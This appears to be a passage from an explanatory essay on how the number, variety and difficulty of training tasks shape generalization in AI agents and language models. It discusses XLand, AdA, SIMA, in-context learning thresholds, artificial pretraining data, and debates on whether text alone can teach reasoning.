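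Most of these tasks are useless for training any given agent, because it already finds them easy or cannot score on them at all. The system therefore ran each candidate task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acted at random. It kept the task for training only if the agent usually beat the random player, the random player did poorly, and the agent had not yet mastered the task. Several agents trained side by side, and the better ones passed on their weights and filter settings. The researchers repeated this process for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one and also played against earlier winners.

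They then tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks with games and landscapes it had not seen in training. It scored at some point in 95 percent of them, and the researchers judged that the rest were impossible even for a person. This is a low bar, because a single moment of reward in a two-minute game counts as success. On a stricter measure, the agent's median score was 112 percent of a reference score derived from other trained agents, but this measure doesn't compare it with people. On 42 games that the researchers wrote by hand, including a version of capture the flag, it earned on average at least 65 percent of the best possible score.

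Some of the agent's behaviour in the handwritten games went beyond anything that the generator could have produced. In one game, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, although landscapes in training always had ramps. The agent threw objects about until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. In another game, it had to place a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping those two apart. It moved the cubes around for about 50 seconds and stopped when they were arranged correctly, although it could not see its reward.

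Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent falls back on experimenting when it doesn't know what to do. Trying things and checking the result is useful in many games, and it is roughly what one would hope an agent learns from diverse training data. But the researchers picked these examples, so they show what the agent could do, not how often it did it.

### Why unfamiliar tasks push an agent to learn

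In the original XLand, the physics never changed and the agent could always see its own goal, so it rarely had to discover a rule. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, gave each task its own rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The tasks often hide some or all of their rules from the agent, and some rules destroy objects the agent needs.

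The new system, called the Adaptive Agent (AdA), gets between one and six attempts at each training task. The world resets after every attempt, but AdA keeps its memory until the last attempt is over. Its memory is then wiped, and it moves on to another task.

A simplified case shows why this arrangement rewards learning. Suppose a task contains four pairs of objects. One pair produces the cube that the agent needs, and any other pair ruins the attempt. The correct pair differs from task to task, and the agent can't tell from the scene which it is. An agent that always tries the same pair will succeed on average in 1.5 of its six attempts. An agent that tries a new pair after each failure, and then repeats whatever worked, will average 4.5. RL adjusts the weights towards the second strategy because it gets three times as much reward. The outer loop of training has then produced an inner loop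 that learns in context.

With only one task, the agent could score six out of six by memorising the correct pair and would not need to search. Even with a thousand tasks, it might recognise each landscape and recall the answer. Memorising answers takes more memory as the number of tasks grows, while the general search procedure stays the same size.

AdA's scores improved with extra attempts on over 80 percent of 1,000 held-out tasks. The researchers also had 100 people play 30 handwritten tasks, and AdA improved over successive attempts about as fast as the people did. The people had prepared with 23 practice tasks, while AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, or roughly 400 years of play at the speed at which it acts. AdA therefore needed far more experience than a person to learn to adapt about as fast on these tasks.

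The inner loop was also limited by the timescale of its training. Agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13. When the researchers raised the training maximum to 24 attempts and lengthened the agent's memory to match, the agent kept adapting in sessions of more than 30 minutes.

Varied tasks were not enough, because the agent also needed a network that could use its past experience. A standard recurrent network, which compresses all past input into one running summary, failed to adapt. Adding attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer retrieve information from particular earlier moments, largely solved the problem.

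### Separating number, variety and difficulty

A larger corpus usually has more tasks, more kinds of task and more hard tasks. Bauer and colleagues ran several experiments that partly separate these factors.

To test whether the number of tasks matters, they trained agents for the same number of steps on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. Agents with the larger pool did better on held-out tasks, particularly the ones agents found hardest, and the larger of two networks benefited more. But the agents saw much less variety than these counts suggest. The smaller pool combines 4,000 landscapes with 50,000 games, and the larger combines 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. A typical session lasts about 650 steps and the system repeats each selected task for 30 sessions, so 25 billion steps leave time for only one or two million tasks, far fewer than even the smaller pool contains.

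The larger pool probably helped because each part of it came up less often. If the selection was roughly even, an agent with the smaller pool saw each landscape in about 300 different tasks, compared with about 25 for the larger pool. The numbers of distinct landscapes and games therefore seem to be what matters, and multiplying them together greatly exaggerates the size of the corpus. Seth and colleagues counted only the longest recipes in Banyan for a similar reason.

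To test the effect of variety, the researchers replaced the landscapes with a single empty room. They kept the same number of games and used 5,000 starting positions for the objects, which made slightly more tasks than the pool with 4,000 landscapes. In the empty room, performance improved with network size up to about 42 million parameters and then got worse. With varied landscapes, it kept improving up to the largest network compared, which had 75 million parameters.

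This suggests that a large network needs varied tasks to use its capacity. However, the two groups of agents had started by imitating different teachers, and each was tested in its own kind of world. Rugged landscapes are also harder to cross than an empty room, so we can't tell whether variety or difficulty made the difference.

The evidence on difficulty is clearer. The researchers kept the pool the same and changed only how the system picked tasks from it. One group of agents received random tasks, another received tasks chosen by a filter much like XLand's, and a third received tasks chosen by a method that keeps returning to those where the agent's predictions of reward are furthest off. Both selective methods did much better than random choice, even after accounting for the computation spent on selecting tasks. The tasks they chose also became more complex as the agents improved, although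 neither method was designed to select for complexity.

In XLand, removing the filter cut performance on the agent's weaker tasks by about 65 percent, the largest drop from removing any component in that comparison. Early in training, agents learned nothing useful if they had neither the filter nor an extra reward scheme that encouraged them to keep changing things in the world.

These findings bear on Ngo's question of whether a favourable training path can lead to a general system. The same vast space of tasks produced either a capable agent or a very weak one, depending on the order of the tasks. So the hard-paths view is right that variety alone may not be enough. But a fairly simple automatic rule found a good order, and developers didn't have to know in advance which features of the world mattered. This is some evidence for the easy-paths view, at least for the modest kind of generality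 these agents reached.

We can't tell from these experiments how much of the agents' overall success came from their tasks. AdA trained for about four weeks on 64 specialised chips, after another week to train its teacher, and was still improving when training stopped. A network of 265 million parameters did worse than a much smaller one unless it first learned from a teacher. Bigger networks gained the most from bigger pools of tasks, but they take more computation to train, so getting the full benefit of more tasks also requires more computation.

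### Procedural variety and variety of rules

A generator adds *procedural variety* when it rearranges things within fixed rules, as in new levels of CoinRun. Tasks have *variety of rules* when they differ in what actions do or what counts as winning. The table shows what varied for a single agent in each experiment.

| Training tasks | Layout | Goal | Rules of the world | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
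| CoinRun | varied | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| One Procgen game | varied | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| XLand | varied | varied | fixed | fixed |
| Adaptive Agent | varied | varied | varied within one format | fixed |

XLand's goals vary a great deal, but all of them describe where players and objects are and who can see or hold what. The Adaptive Agent's rules all have the same form, in which some objects disappear and others may replace them. Both systems keep the same gravity, movement and small set of shapes and colours. Stooke and colleagues chose this consistency so that tasks would vary gradually, which makes it easier for an agent to build on earlier skills.

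Held-out tasks mostly share these limits because they come from the same generator. They can show that an agent has learned the generator's world, but even a perfect score wouldn't show how well it would do in a different one. The handwritten tasks test a little more. One of AdA's requires the player to use one object as a tool to move another. People managed this, but AdA did not, and such situations are extremely rare in its training tasks. Human demonstrations helped AdA with some handwritten tasks but could not make up for the gaps in its training.

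Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, argue that research on games has mostly stayed within such limits. In their view, even competitions in general game playing produce agents that adapt to one game or to a range of similar ones. They propose testing an agent that has learned ordinary chess first on variants, such as chess with a random starting position or new pieces, and then on a different game such as poker or backgammon. The agent would see only five or ten demonstration games and would have no simulator for planning ahead. In the most extreme version, the rules could change without warning mid-game.

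This would separate the two kinds of variety much better than new levels do, but failure in the second stage would be hard to interpret. A person who moves from chess to poker already knows about cards, money and bluffing, none of which chess teaches. An agent trained only on chess might fail because its learning algorithm is narrow, or because its training data contained nothing it could build on to learn poker. To tell which, researchers would have to train the same algorithm on broader data and repeat the test. Samothrakis and colleagues made their proposal without running any experiments.

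*Witness* and ARC-AGI-3 have since moved some way in this direction, though each keeps to one visual format.

### From generated tasks to commercial games

More recent projects have taken one of two routes. Some still use generated worlds, but on a larger scale. In *Kinetix* (2024), Matthews, Beukman and colleagues trained an agent on tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles, including walking robots, grasping arms and simple video games. The agent could solve some handmade puzzles it had never seen. After further training on a particular puzzle, it also did better than agents trained on that puzzle from scratch, and it solved some puzzles on which those agents failed completely. The puzzles varied much more in their machines and layouts than in their goals, because the aim was always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones.

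The other route is to use games that people designed to be different from each other. In March 2024 Google DeepMind introduced SIMA, an agent that looks at the screen, receives an instruction such as "climb the ladder", and operates a keyboard and mouse. It learned by imitating recordings of people in nine commercial games and a few research environments. SIMA did better than specialist agents, each trained on only one game, on the specialists' own games. Versions of SIMA trained without one of the games did nearly as well on that game, on average, as its specialist.

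This is some of the most direct evidence that experience of several games helps with another. The skills were basic, though, and most took about ten seconds. The shared keyboard and mouse controls also made transfer easier, since the W key moves a character forward in many games. And SIMA was trained on more recordings in total than any specialist, so its advantage could come partly from the amount of data, not only its variety.

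SIMA 2 followed in November 2025, with Google's Gemini language model at its core. The first SIMA had completed 31 percent of a set of more complex tasks, while people completed 71 percent. Google DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate. SIMA 2 also completed tasks in two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and a research version of *Minecraft*. After learning from human demonstrations, it could improve in a new game by playing alone, with Gemini setting the tasks and scoring the attempts. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the agent still struggled with very long tasks and had only a short memory of what it had done.

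NVIDIA and its partners trained NitroGen, released in December 2025, on a much broader corpus of 40,000 hours of online videos covering more than 1,000 games. From these it learned to map screen images to controller actions. To test whether this helped with an unseen game, the researchers gave NitroGen and an untrained network the same limited training on that game. In the best case, NitroGen's success rate was 52 percent higher in relative terms, which would raise a rate of 40 percent to about 61 percent. That is a useful gain, but it is far from mastering new games on sight.

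These agents play games with truly different rules, which CoinRun and XLand could not offer, but the researchers have much less control over the games. Nobody can vary the physics of a commercial game one step at a time or measure how different two such games are. SIMA 2 is also harder to interpret because Gemini had been trained on text about Vikings, mining and *Minecraft* before the agent entered a game, so the agent's success in an unfamiliar world may come more from text than from the games in its training. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same language model for equal lengths of time, some on one game and others on many, and comparing them in a game that none had played.

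## What small transformers learn from controlled and artificial data

Nobody can count the tasks in a commercial game or in the text of the web, so researchers who want to know how many tasks a learner needs often write the tasks themselves and train small transformers on them. They can train many networks that differ only in the number or mix of tasks. If the tasks are simple enough, they can also calculate the best possible predictions, which helps them work out what method a network has learned. However, such tasks are very different from the work people want AI systems to do.

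### When a network stops relying on the tasks it knows

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses very simple tasks, each defined by eight hidden weights. An example consists of eight random numbers and an answer, which is the weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. The transformer sees up to 16 examples of one task in its input and predicts each answer from the examples before it.

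The researchers trained each network on a fixed pool of tasks. The numbers and the noise are new every time, so a network can't memorise answers, but it can memorise the weights of the tasks in the pool. That leaves two sensible ways to make predictions:

- The *pool predictor* compares the examples with every task in the pool and averages the weights of those tasks, giving the most influence to the ones that fit best.
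- *Ridge regression* ignores the pool and works out the weights from the examples alone, with a slight preference for small weights.

Suppose each task has one weight and the pool contains two tasks, "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5". The input shows that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6, and asks about 10. The pool predictor predicts 20, because doubling is the closest task in the pool. Ridge regression predicts about 29, close to the correct answer of 30. On tasks from the pool, the pool predictor is more accurate because it has fewer tasks to consider. The researchers could tell which method a transformer resembled by comparing its predictions with those of both methods.

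With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer behaved like the pool predictor and did badly on new tasks. With larger pools, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. Training longer on the same pool made networks with smaller pools rely more on the pool, as one would expect. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and longer training on the same tasks made the network better at tasks it had never seen. At 32,768 tasks, it did as well on new tasks as ridge regression, the best possible method for them.

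This is almost the opposite of Ngo's hard-paths case, in which training gets stuck on narrow tricks even though a general method would score higher. Here the network learned the general method, although the pool predictor would have scored higher in training. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process steers networks away from memorising, but they did not identify it. They also tested two simpler explanations. Training a smaller network four times as long did not change its threshold, so the networks had probably not just run out of time to memorise. The networks also had not simply memorised the pool imprecisely, because they outperformed an optimally blurred version of the pool predictor.

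The threshold depends on both the learner and the tasks. For the smaller network it was only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks. Making that network deeper or wider raised the threshold, presumably because larger networks can memorise more. A penalty on large weights lowered it but also made predictions worse. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of hidden weights per task doubled, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 weights to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32. This is encouraging because the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, so a pool that covered it evenly would have to grow exponentially too.

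### What later studies add to the threshold

The new tasks in this experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so they were new only in a limited sense. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* treats the spread of the training tasks as a kind of diversity separate from their number. Its networks needed tasks spread to about 120 degrees from a central direction to generalize beyond the training distribution, and that angle stayed nearly the same however many weights the tasks had. The researchers saw similar transitions to generalization when they added noise or used nonlinear problems. A developer could therefore train on a million tasks from one part of the space, well past Raventós's threshold, and still have a system that fails elsewhere.

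Other studies have found the switch in different settings. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), each task is a chain, a set of probabilities for which symbol follows which. With more than about 256 chains, the networks could memorise only some of them. The researchers estimate, by extrapolating from that decline, that a network would memorise none at about 5,000 chains. They got a similar figure from the time a network took to memorise. They hypothesise that above this level a network settles on the general method and never goes back to memorising.

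*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the pattern in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Error on new tasks rises during training if the model is trained on few tasks, but falls steadily if it is trained on many. Tasks with more dimensions again require a larger pool of training tasks.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner that uses fixed features with one that learns its own. Each was trained on pools of 24 to 192 tasks, with the total number of training inputs held at 1.2 million. For both, a larger pool narrowed the gap in accuracy between training tasks and new ones. The learner with fixed features improved on new tasks but became less accurate on its training tasks, while the one that learns its own features mainly improved on new tasks. So a learner can become more general without losing much accuracy on familiar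 tasks.

These studies support the existence of the switch, but not a particular threshold for it. Nobody can apply the figure of 16,000 to a language model because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them. Their more useful result for developers is that, below the threshold, adding data without adding tasks made networks worse at new tasks.

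### A learning algorithm trained on scrambled digits

Regression tasks all have the same mathematical form. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tried to train a network that could learn to classify images of kinds it had never seen. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To make a task, they replaced each pixel with a random weighted sum of all the pixels in its image, using the same weights for every image in the task, and shuffled the labels, so that 3s might be labelled 7. The network receives a series of scrambled images with their labels and then has to label another.

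What the network learned depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, it memorised them all and labelled the first image in a series as accurately as the last. With more, it improved as it saw more examples, but only on tasks from its training, because it used the examples to recognise the task. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new scrambles and even on pictures of clothing.

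The table shows how often the transformer labelled an image correctly after 99 examples. Guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. The transformer's weights did not change during these tests. The comparison network learned each task from scratch by ordinary gradient training, adjusting its weights after every example.

| Images | Transformer trained on scrambled digits | Ordinary training from scratch |
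|---|---|---|
| Digits | 74% | 70% |
| Clothing | 62% | 51% |
| Japanese characters | 53% | 38% |
| Colour photographs | 19% | 15% |
| House numbers | 15% | 10% |

A network trained only on digits had therefore learned a procedure that beat a standard hand-designed algorithm when given so few examples. It also perfectly learned sets of random inputs with random labels, so it was not just looking for things that resemble digits. A method with more built-in structure did somewhat better on all the image collections, and the transformer did poorly on photographs and house numbers.

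All 8,192 tasks came from a single collection of digits, but the scrambling left almost no way to solve them except by learning from the examples. So a corpus may need variety less in its subject matter than in whatever a learner could otherwise memorise.

Adding tasks also slowed learning. In one experiment, the error barely changed for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. With more tasks this plateau lasted longer, and networks with too many were still stuck when training stopped at 50,000 steps. Processing more tasks at each step shortened the plateau, and using the same label order for a fraction of the tasks in each step removed it completely. The shared order gave the network something easy to memorise, and it then developed the ability to learn. The imaginary environment with 100 tasks that illustrated Ngo's argument had a similar obstacle, since a part of the general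 method brought no reward until the other parts were in place. In this experiment, a small change to the mix of tasks was enough to overcome the obstacle.

Kirsch and colleagues also compared several kinds of network and found that the size of a network's memory for recent inputs predicted its success much better than its number of weights did. Transformers have a particularly large memory because they can access every earlier example.

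### Which features of data make a network learn from its input

The tasks in those experiments forced the network to learn from examples. Language models acquire in-context learning from predicting text, even though ordinary pre-training has no such tasks built in. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for features of text that might explain this.

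One candidate is *burstiness*, the tendency of a word to appear in clusters. A minor character's surname may appear twenty times in one chapter and in no other book. A reader has to look back a few pages to learn who the character is, because nothing they read before this book will help. Text also contains an enormous number of rare words, and many words change meaning with context.

To test these features separately, the researchers used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each input contained eight characters with their labels, followed by one more character for the network to label. In a bursty input, the final character also appeared three times among the eight. In the basic version, each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either look back at the input or remember the label from earlier training. The researchers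 then tested the two abilities separately, using new characters with arbitrary labels to test learning from the input, and familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the input to test memory.

More bursty inputs made networks better at learning from the input and worse at remembering. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. Networks also learned more from the input when each character had several possible labels or appeared in different people's handwriting. Learning from the input required both burstiness and a large number of characters.

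A useful system needs both abilities, but networks in these experiments gained one at the expense of the other unless the researchers made some characters much more common than others. In many languages, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on, a pattern known as *Zipf's law*. When the character frequencies followed this pattern, the network remembered the common characters and could still learn new ones from its input. It lost the ability to learn new ones when the frequencies were much more skewed, and it remembered almost nothing when all characters were equally common.

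This complicates the idea that a good corpus contains as many different tasks as possible in equal amounts. Chan and colleagues note that people who build data sets often make them more uniform on purpose, which may remove a helpful feature. But their evidence comes from handwritten characters, and the best amount of skew may differ for other data. The type of network also matters. Recurrent networks with the same number of weights never did better than guessing on new characters, much as DeepMind's Adaptive Agent failed to adapt without attention.

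### Training on the output of random programs

A computer can generate unlimited data with the features that Chan and colleagues identified: bursts, rare symbols and changing meanings. A general learner might therefore not need any human data.

The most ambitious version of this idea starts from *Solomonoff induction*, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts the next symbol in a sequence by combining the predictions of every program that could have produced the sequence so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. For the sequence 01010101, a short program that repeats "01" would predict 0 next. Longer programs that print these eight digits and then switch to something else count for much less. If the shortest program that produces a sequence is N bits long, the method makes fewer than N errors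 and then predicts the rest perfectly.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train neural networks to approximate it. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs, which were up to 256 symbols long. Random generation produces short programs more often, so the data has roughly the right weighting without anyone calculating it. The researchers prove that a network with unlimited capacity and unlimited data of this kind would approach Solomonoff's method, provided training can find the solution.

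Larger networks predicted the programs' output better, but training on random programs helped only a little with other problems. On 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing a string of symbols, the transformers showed what Grau-Moya and colleagues call "a small increase in accuracy". On random sequences in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, benefited the most. Transformers trained directly on the 15 tasks failed when the sequences were four times as long as in training, which suggests that they had not fully learned the underlying procedures.

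A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but this is too unlikely to ever happen in practice. Grau-Moya and colleagues accept that random programs need not make human tasks likely, and say that text has an advantage because people wrote it. They suggest choosing programs less evenly, and prove that this keeps the universal guarantee under mild conditions, mainly that every program keeps some chance of selection. In their own programming language, this method produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

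The guarantee may also matter less than it seems to. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions whether the method is a good ideal for machine learning, and cites the no-free-lunch results as a reason to think that no learning method is truly universal.

### One simple rule at a time

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, went to the other extreme and trained each network on a single rule for an *elementary cellular automaton*, a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells can be in eight combinations, and a rule specifies the next state for each combination, so there are 256 possible rules. Some rules quickly produce a blank row or a repeating pattern, others produce something close to random noise, and a few produce intricate structures.

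The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the behaviour of each rule they selected. They then froze everything except the input and output layers, which they trained on new problems: simple and harder visual puzzles modelled on Chollet's, the moves in strong players' chess games, and Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. The table shows how closely the results followed the complexity of each rule's patterns, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

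| New problem | What the researchers measured | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Simple puzzles | speed of learning | 0.73 |
| Harder puzzles | speed of learning | 0.39 |
| Chess | share of moves predicted | 0.44 |
| Nim | speed of learning | 0.63 |

Networks trained on complex rules generally did better than those trained on simple ones, but some chaotic rules led to poor results on the harder puzzles and chess. A plausible reason is that a network learns little from a pattern that is too easy to predict or that looks like noise. Networks also learned the simple puzzles much more slowly when the researchers shuffled the steps. Those trained on complex rules made more use of earlier rows, even though the latest row is enough to work out the next.

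Zhang and colleagues' results are much too weak to support their conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity. On the harder puzzles, complexity accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation between networks. None of the networks could do anything with chess until the researchers trained part of each network on chess games, and most never got above 20 percent accuracy in Nim. Training on the automata did give the networks a better starting point.

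But it is still surprising that training on a single rule gave a better starting point. Data generated by one eight-bit rule has very little diversity, yet the structure a network learned from it was apparently useful for chess. This is some evidence that one rich source can teach more than its number of tasks would suggest. Since each network saw only one rule, we can't tell from this experiment whether a mixture would have done better.

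### Brackets before English

A more practical use of artificial data is to train a language model on it briefly before training on text. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) trained models first on data with one kind of formal structure, then on limited amounts of English, Japanese or Basque. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues examined which kinds of structure help.

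They mainly used strings of brackets. In some, the brackets nest, as in ([{}]), and in others they can cross, as in ([{])}, but every bracket that opens must close. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to keep track of brackets that opened much earlier. English has similar long-distance links. In "the keys that the man left on the table are missing", "are" has to agree with "keys", although two other nouns come in between.

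Crossing brackets worked best. In the largest experiment, one model with a billion parameters trained only on about 1.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Another trained first on about 30 million tokens of brackets, then on text, and needed a third less data in total to predict text equally well. Each token of brackets replaced about 17 tokens of text. The model trained on brackets first was also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, though not on every kind of grammar.

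Only some artificial data had this effect. Random strings made the model worse, and strings that repeated themselves, as in 123123, did not help it predict text. Strings with the same short-range patterns as the brackets but no matching rule were less useful than properly matched brackets. Too many brackets also did harm. In a smaller model, the benefit of crossing brackets peaked after 500 training steps.

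Others have since tried artificial data on a larger scale. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses patterns generated by automata whose rules are small neural networks, and selects the patterns by their complexity. Models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters trained first on these patterns, then on web text, mathematics or code. They learned up to 1.6 times as fast, and their *perplexity* improved by up to 6 percent. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next. A perplexity of 20 means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) extends the search to music and protein sequences.

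*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) disputes how useful this first stage is. It puts the gain in the largest experiment by Hu and colleagues at only about 0.6 percent of the final error, or about 2 percent in perplexity. A gain this small can still save a third of the data, because error falls so slowly late in training that even a tiny improvement takes a great deal of text. The paper also reports that removing one part of the training recipe improved the text-only model enough to close the gap.

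Their most important comparison showed that, even when text was scarce, training on the same text again helped more than any of the artificial data they tried. They also found that a model gradually loses what it learned from artificial data once it starts training on text, much as Parter's circuits lost their flexibility under a fixed goal. They conclude that putting all the artificial data at the start is a poor way to use it, not that such data is useless. Hu and colleagues had themselves suggested that mixing artificial data with text might work better. The larger gains reported for neural automata are harder to dismiss, but they would be more convincing if they persisted in comparisons with repeated text and the improved recipe.

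### Learning machinery and knowledge

Training on sequences of brackets can teach a model to keep track of which brackets are still open, but not that "perro" is Spanish for "dog". Because that is a fact about Spanish speakers, a model can learn it only from data that reflects how they talk. A useful system needs such knowledge as well as *learning machinery*, the general procedures for finding patterns and using them.

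Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer only on images of digits. After 99 examples, it classified just 19 percent of colour photographs correctly. In another experiment, they first passed every image through a network already trained on ImageNet, so that the transformer received useful features instead of raw pixels. The transformer still trained only on digits, but its accuracy on the photographs rose to about 45 percent. Most of that improvement must have come from what the other network had learned from photographs.

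A model's machinery and its knowledge are not completely separate. When Hu and colleagues removed the parts of their model that training on brackets had not shaped, it lost much more of its skill with word forms than with sentence structure, as one would expect if models learn structure from brackets and vocabulary from text. But the full model also handled word forms better than a model that had never been trained on brackets, so good machinery seems to make knowledge easier to acquire.

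Even an ideal learner that starts with no knowledge of the world has to get that knowledge from somewhere. If the shortest program that could produce a library of text were ten billion bits long, Solomonoff's guarantee would allow almost ten billion errors before the predictions became perfect. That figure is an upper limit, so the learner might make fewer.

A model trained only on artificial data could in principle learn about the world during use, by reading and asking questions as a newcomer would. The in-context learners in these experiments could learn only a little this way. Kirsch's transformer worked with about a hundred examples, whereas ordinary learning algorithms often process millions, and it kept nothing once its input was gone. Artificial data could therefore be enough to train a general-purpose system only if the resulting learner could keep learning from the world for a long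 time and remember what it learned. Otherwise, developers have to put that knowledge into the training corpus.

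## What training on human text has achieved

Most of the knowledge in today's language models comes from text that people wrote. During pre-training, a model learns to give a high probability to the word that really comes next in a passage. Nobody tells the model which skill a passage calls for, and the skills can be very different:

- "She bought three pens at £4 each and paid with a £20 note, so her change was £…"
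- "Everyone on the committee signed the letter. Omar refused to sign it, so he cannot have been on the…"
- "Ana put her keys in the drawer and went out. Ben moved them to the cupboard. When Ana came back for her keys, she opened the…"

To predict "8", a model has to multiply and subtract. "Committee" follows logically from the earlier sentences, and "drawer" depends on where Ana believes the keys are, since they are really in the cupboard. The web also contains computer programs next to their output and questions next to their answers, so the single task of predicting text includes many others.

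A model can sometimes guess these words without the skill, because "committee" has already appeared in its passage and the model may have memorised a common sum. But such shortcuts often fail when the names and numbers change, as they do constantly across billions of pages.

Learning a rare skill reduces training error only slightly, though. Training error is measured in bits, and a model that gives each of ten digits an equal chance has an error of about 3.3 bits per digit, while a model that can do the sum has almost none. If 100 words in every million depend on arithmetic, learning it reduces the error by about 330 bits per million words, far less than learning that "of the" is a common phrase. One would therefore expect arithmetic to appear late, in models large enough to have already learned the common patterns.

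### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's 2019 paper "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" claimed that GPT-2 had begun to learn such tasks solely by predicting text from about eight million web pages. The paper reported that the model could answer some questions, summarise articles and translate a little, though its summaries and translations were poor.

GPT-3, released in 2020, had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2. After seeing a few worked examples in its input, it correctly answered all the two-digit additions it was tested on, 80 percent of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

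These results changed some minds about how special a training environment has to be. Rohin Shah had expected general AI later than many of his peers did, and the hard-paths hypothesis was a central reason. GPT-3 was general enough that he gave more weight to the view that designing an environment wouldn't be too hard, and he moved his forecast earlier. Ngo revised his view in the same direction.

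### Whether to blame the algorithm or the task

Both men still doubted that GPT-3 could reason. Steven Byrnes doubted it too, but he thought GPT-3 had already acquired many human-like concepts from text and was held back by its architecture. He expected people to eventually invent a learning algorithm suited to reasoning, and thought it would become generally intelligent if they ran it on the same text.

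Ngo replied that the content of a model's mind comes from its training task. GPT-3 had learned grammar because the task rewarded it, without anyone building grammar in by, for instance, giving it a separate network for each part of speech. If it had not learned to reason, that was probably because predicting text doesn't require much reasoning, so a better algorithm might not help. He compared GPT-3 to the programs that mastered chess and Go without becoming generally intelligent, although he thought the evidence from GPT-3 was much weaker.

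Shah mostly agreed with Ngo but did not rule out that larger models, or a slightly better algorithm, might be enough to learn reasoning from text. Byrnes held that reasoning needs a procedure that builds possible explanations and checks them while the system is in use, and that a transformer of any size would lack one.

The obvious experiment is to change either the algorithm or the task and keep the other fixed. Developers have since come close to changing only the task by keeping the transformer and adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The resulting models reason far better than GPT-3 did. Ngo suggested something similar in 2020, when he wondered whether people could label the good and bad reasoning in GPT-3's training text.

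This is good evidence against Byrnes's claim that transformers cannot reason. But the comparison is confounded, because the newer models are also larger and were trained on more text. They also write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them propose an idea and check it, much as Byrnes said a reasoner must. His main prediction, that the right algorithm would learn to reason from the same text, is untested because nobody has produced such an algorithm.

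### What people leave out when they write

Ilya Sutskever has described text as a projection of the whole world. In 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that this projection loses most of the process of discovery. A published proof gives the steps that worked but leaves out the failed ideas and the many possibilities that the mathematician dismissed in a moment without knowing why. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, have written about how they think, but even they could observe only a little of their own thinking. A model that learns from finished work may therefore learn to produce things that look like it without gaining the ability that produced the original work.

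He compares this to trying to work out how a metal-casting machine operates by watching commodity prices. The machine affects the prices, so they may contain the information, but very few people would discover casting that way.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher who debated the question with Benson-Tilsen, agreed that writing reveals little about the inner workings of a mind. But he doubted that this would matter as much as Benson-Tilsen thinks, partly because a system can achieve a lot by combining what people already know. For example, if a chemist has shown that A causes B and a physician has shown that B causes C, a model trained on both papers could infer that A causes C, even if nobody has read both. Demski calls the full set of such conclusions the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, a phrase he takes from a participant in an earlier debate. He thinks a system that reached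 it would answer questions better than any human expert.

Induction could take a system further. Demski cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a language model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. For example, a function that multiplies by 3 and adds 1 turns 2 into 7, 3 into 10 and 5 into 16. The model could sometimes write the code for such a function, although its training data never stated the rule. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since a model that already knows about multiplication only has to attach it to a new name. He thought a child who forms the concept of a chair before learning the word has done something harder.

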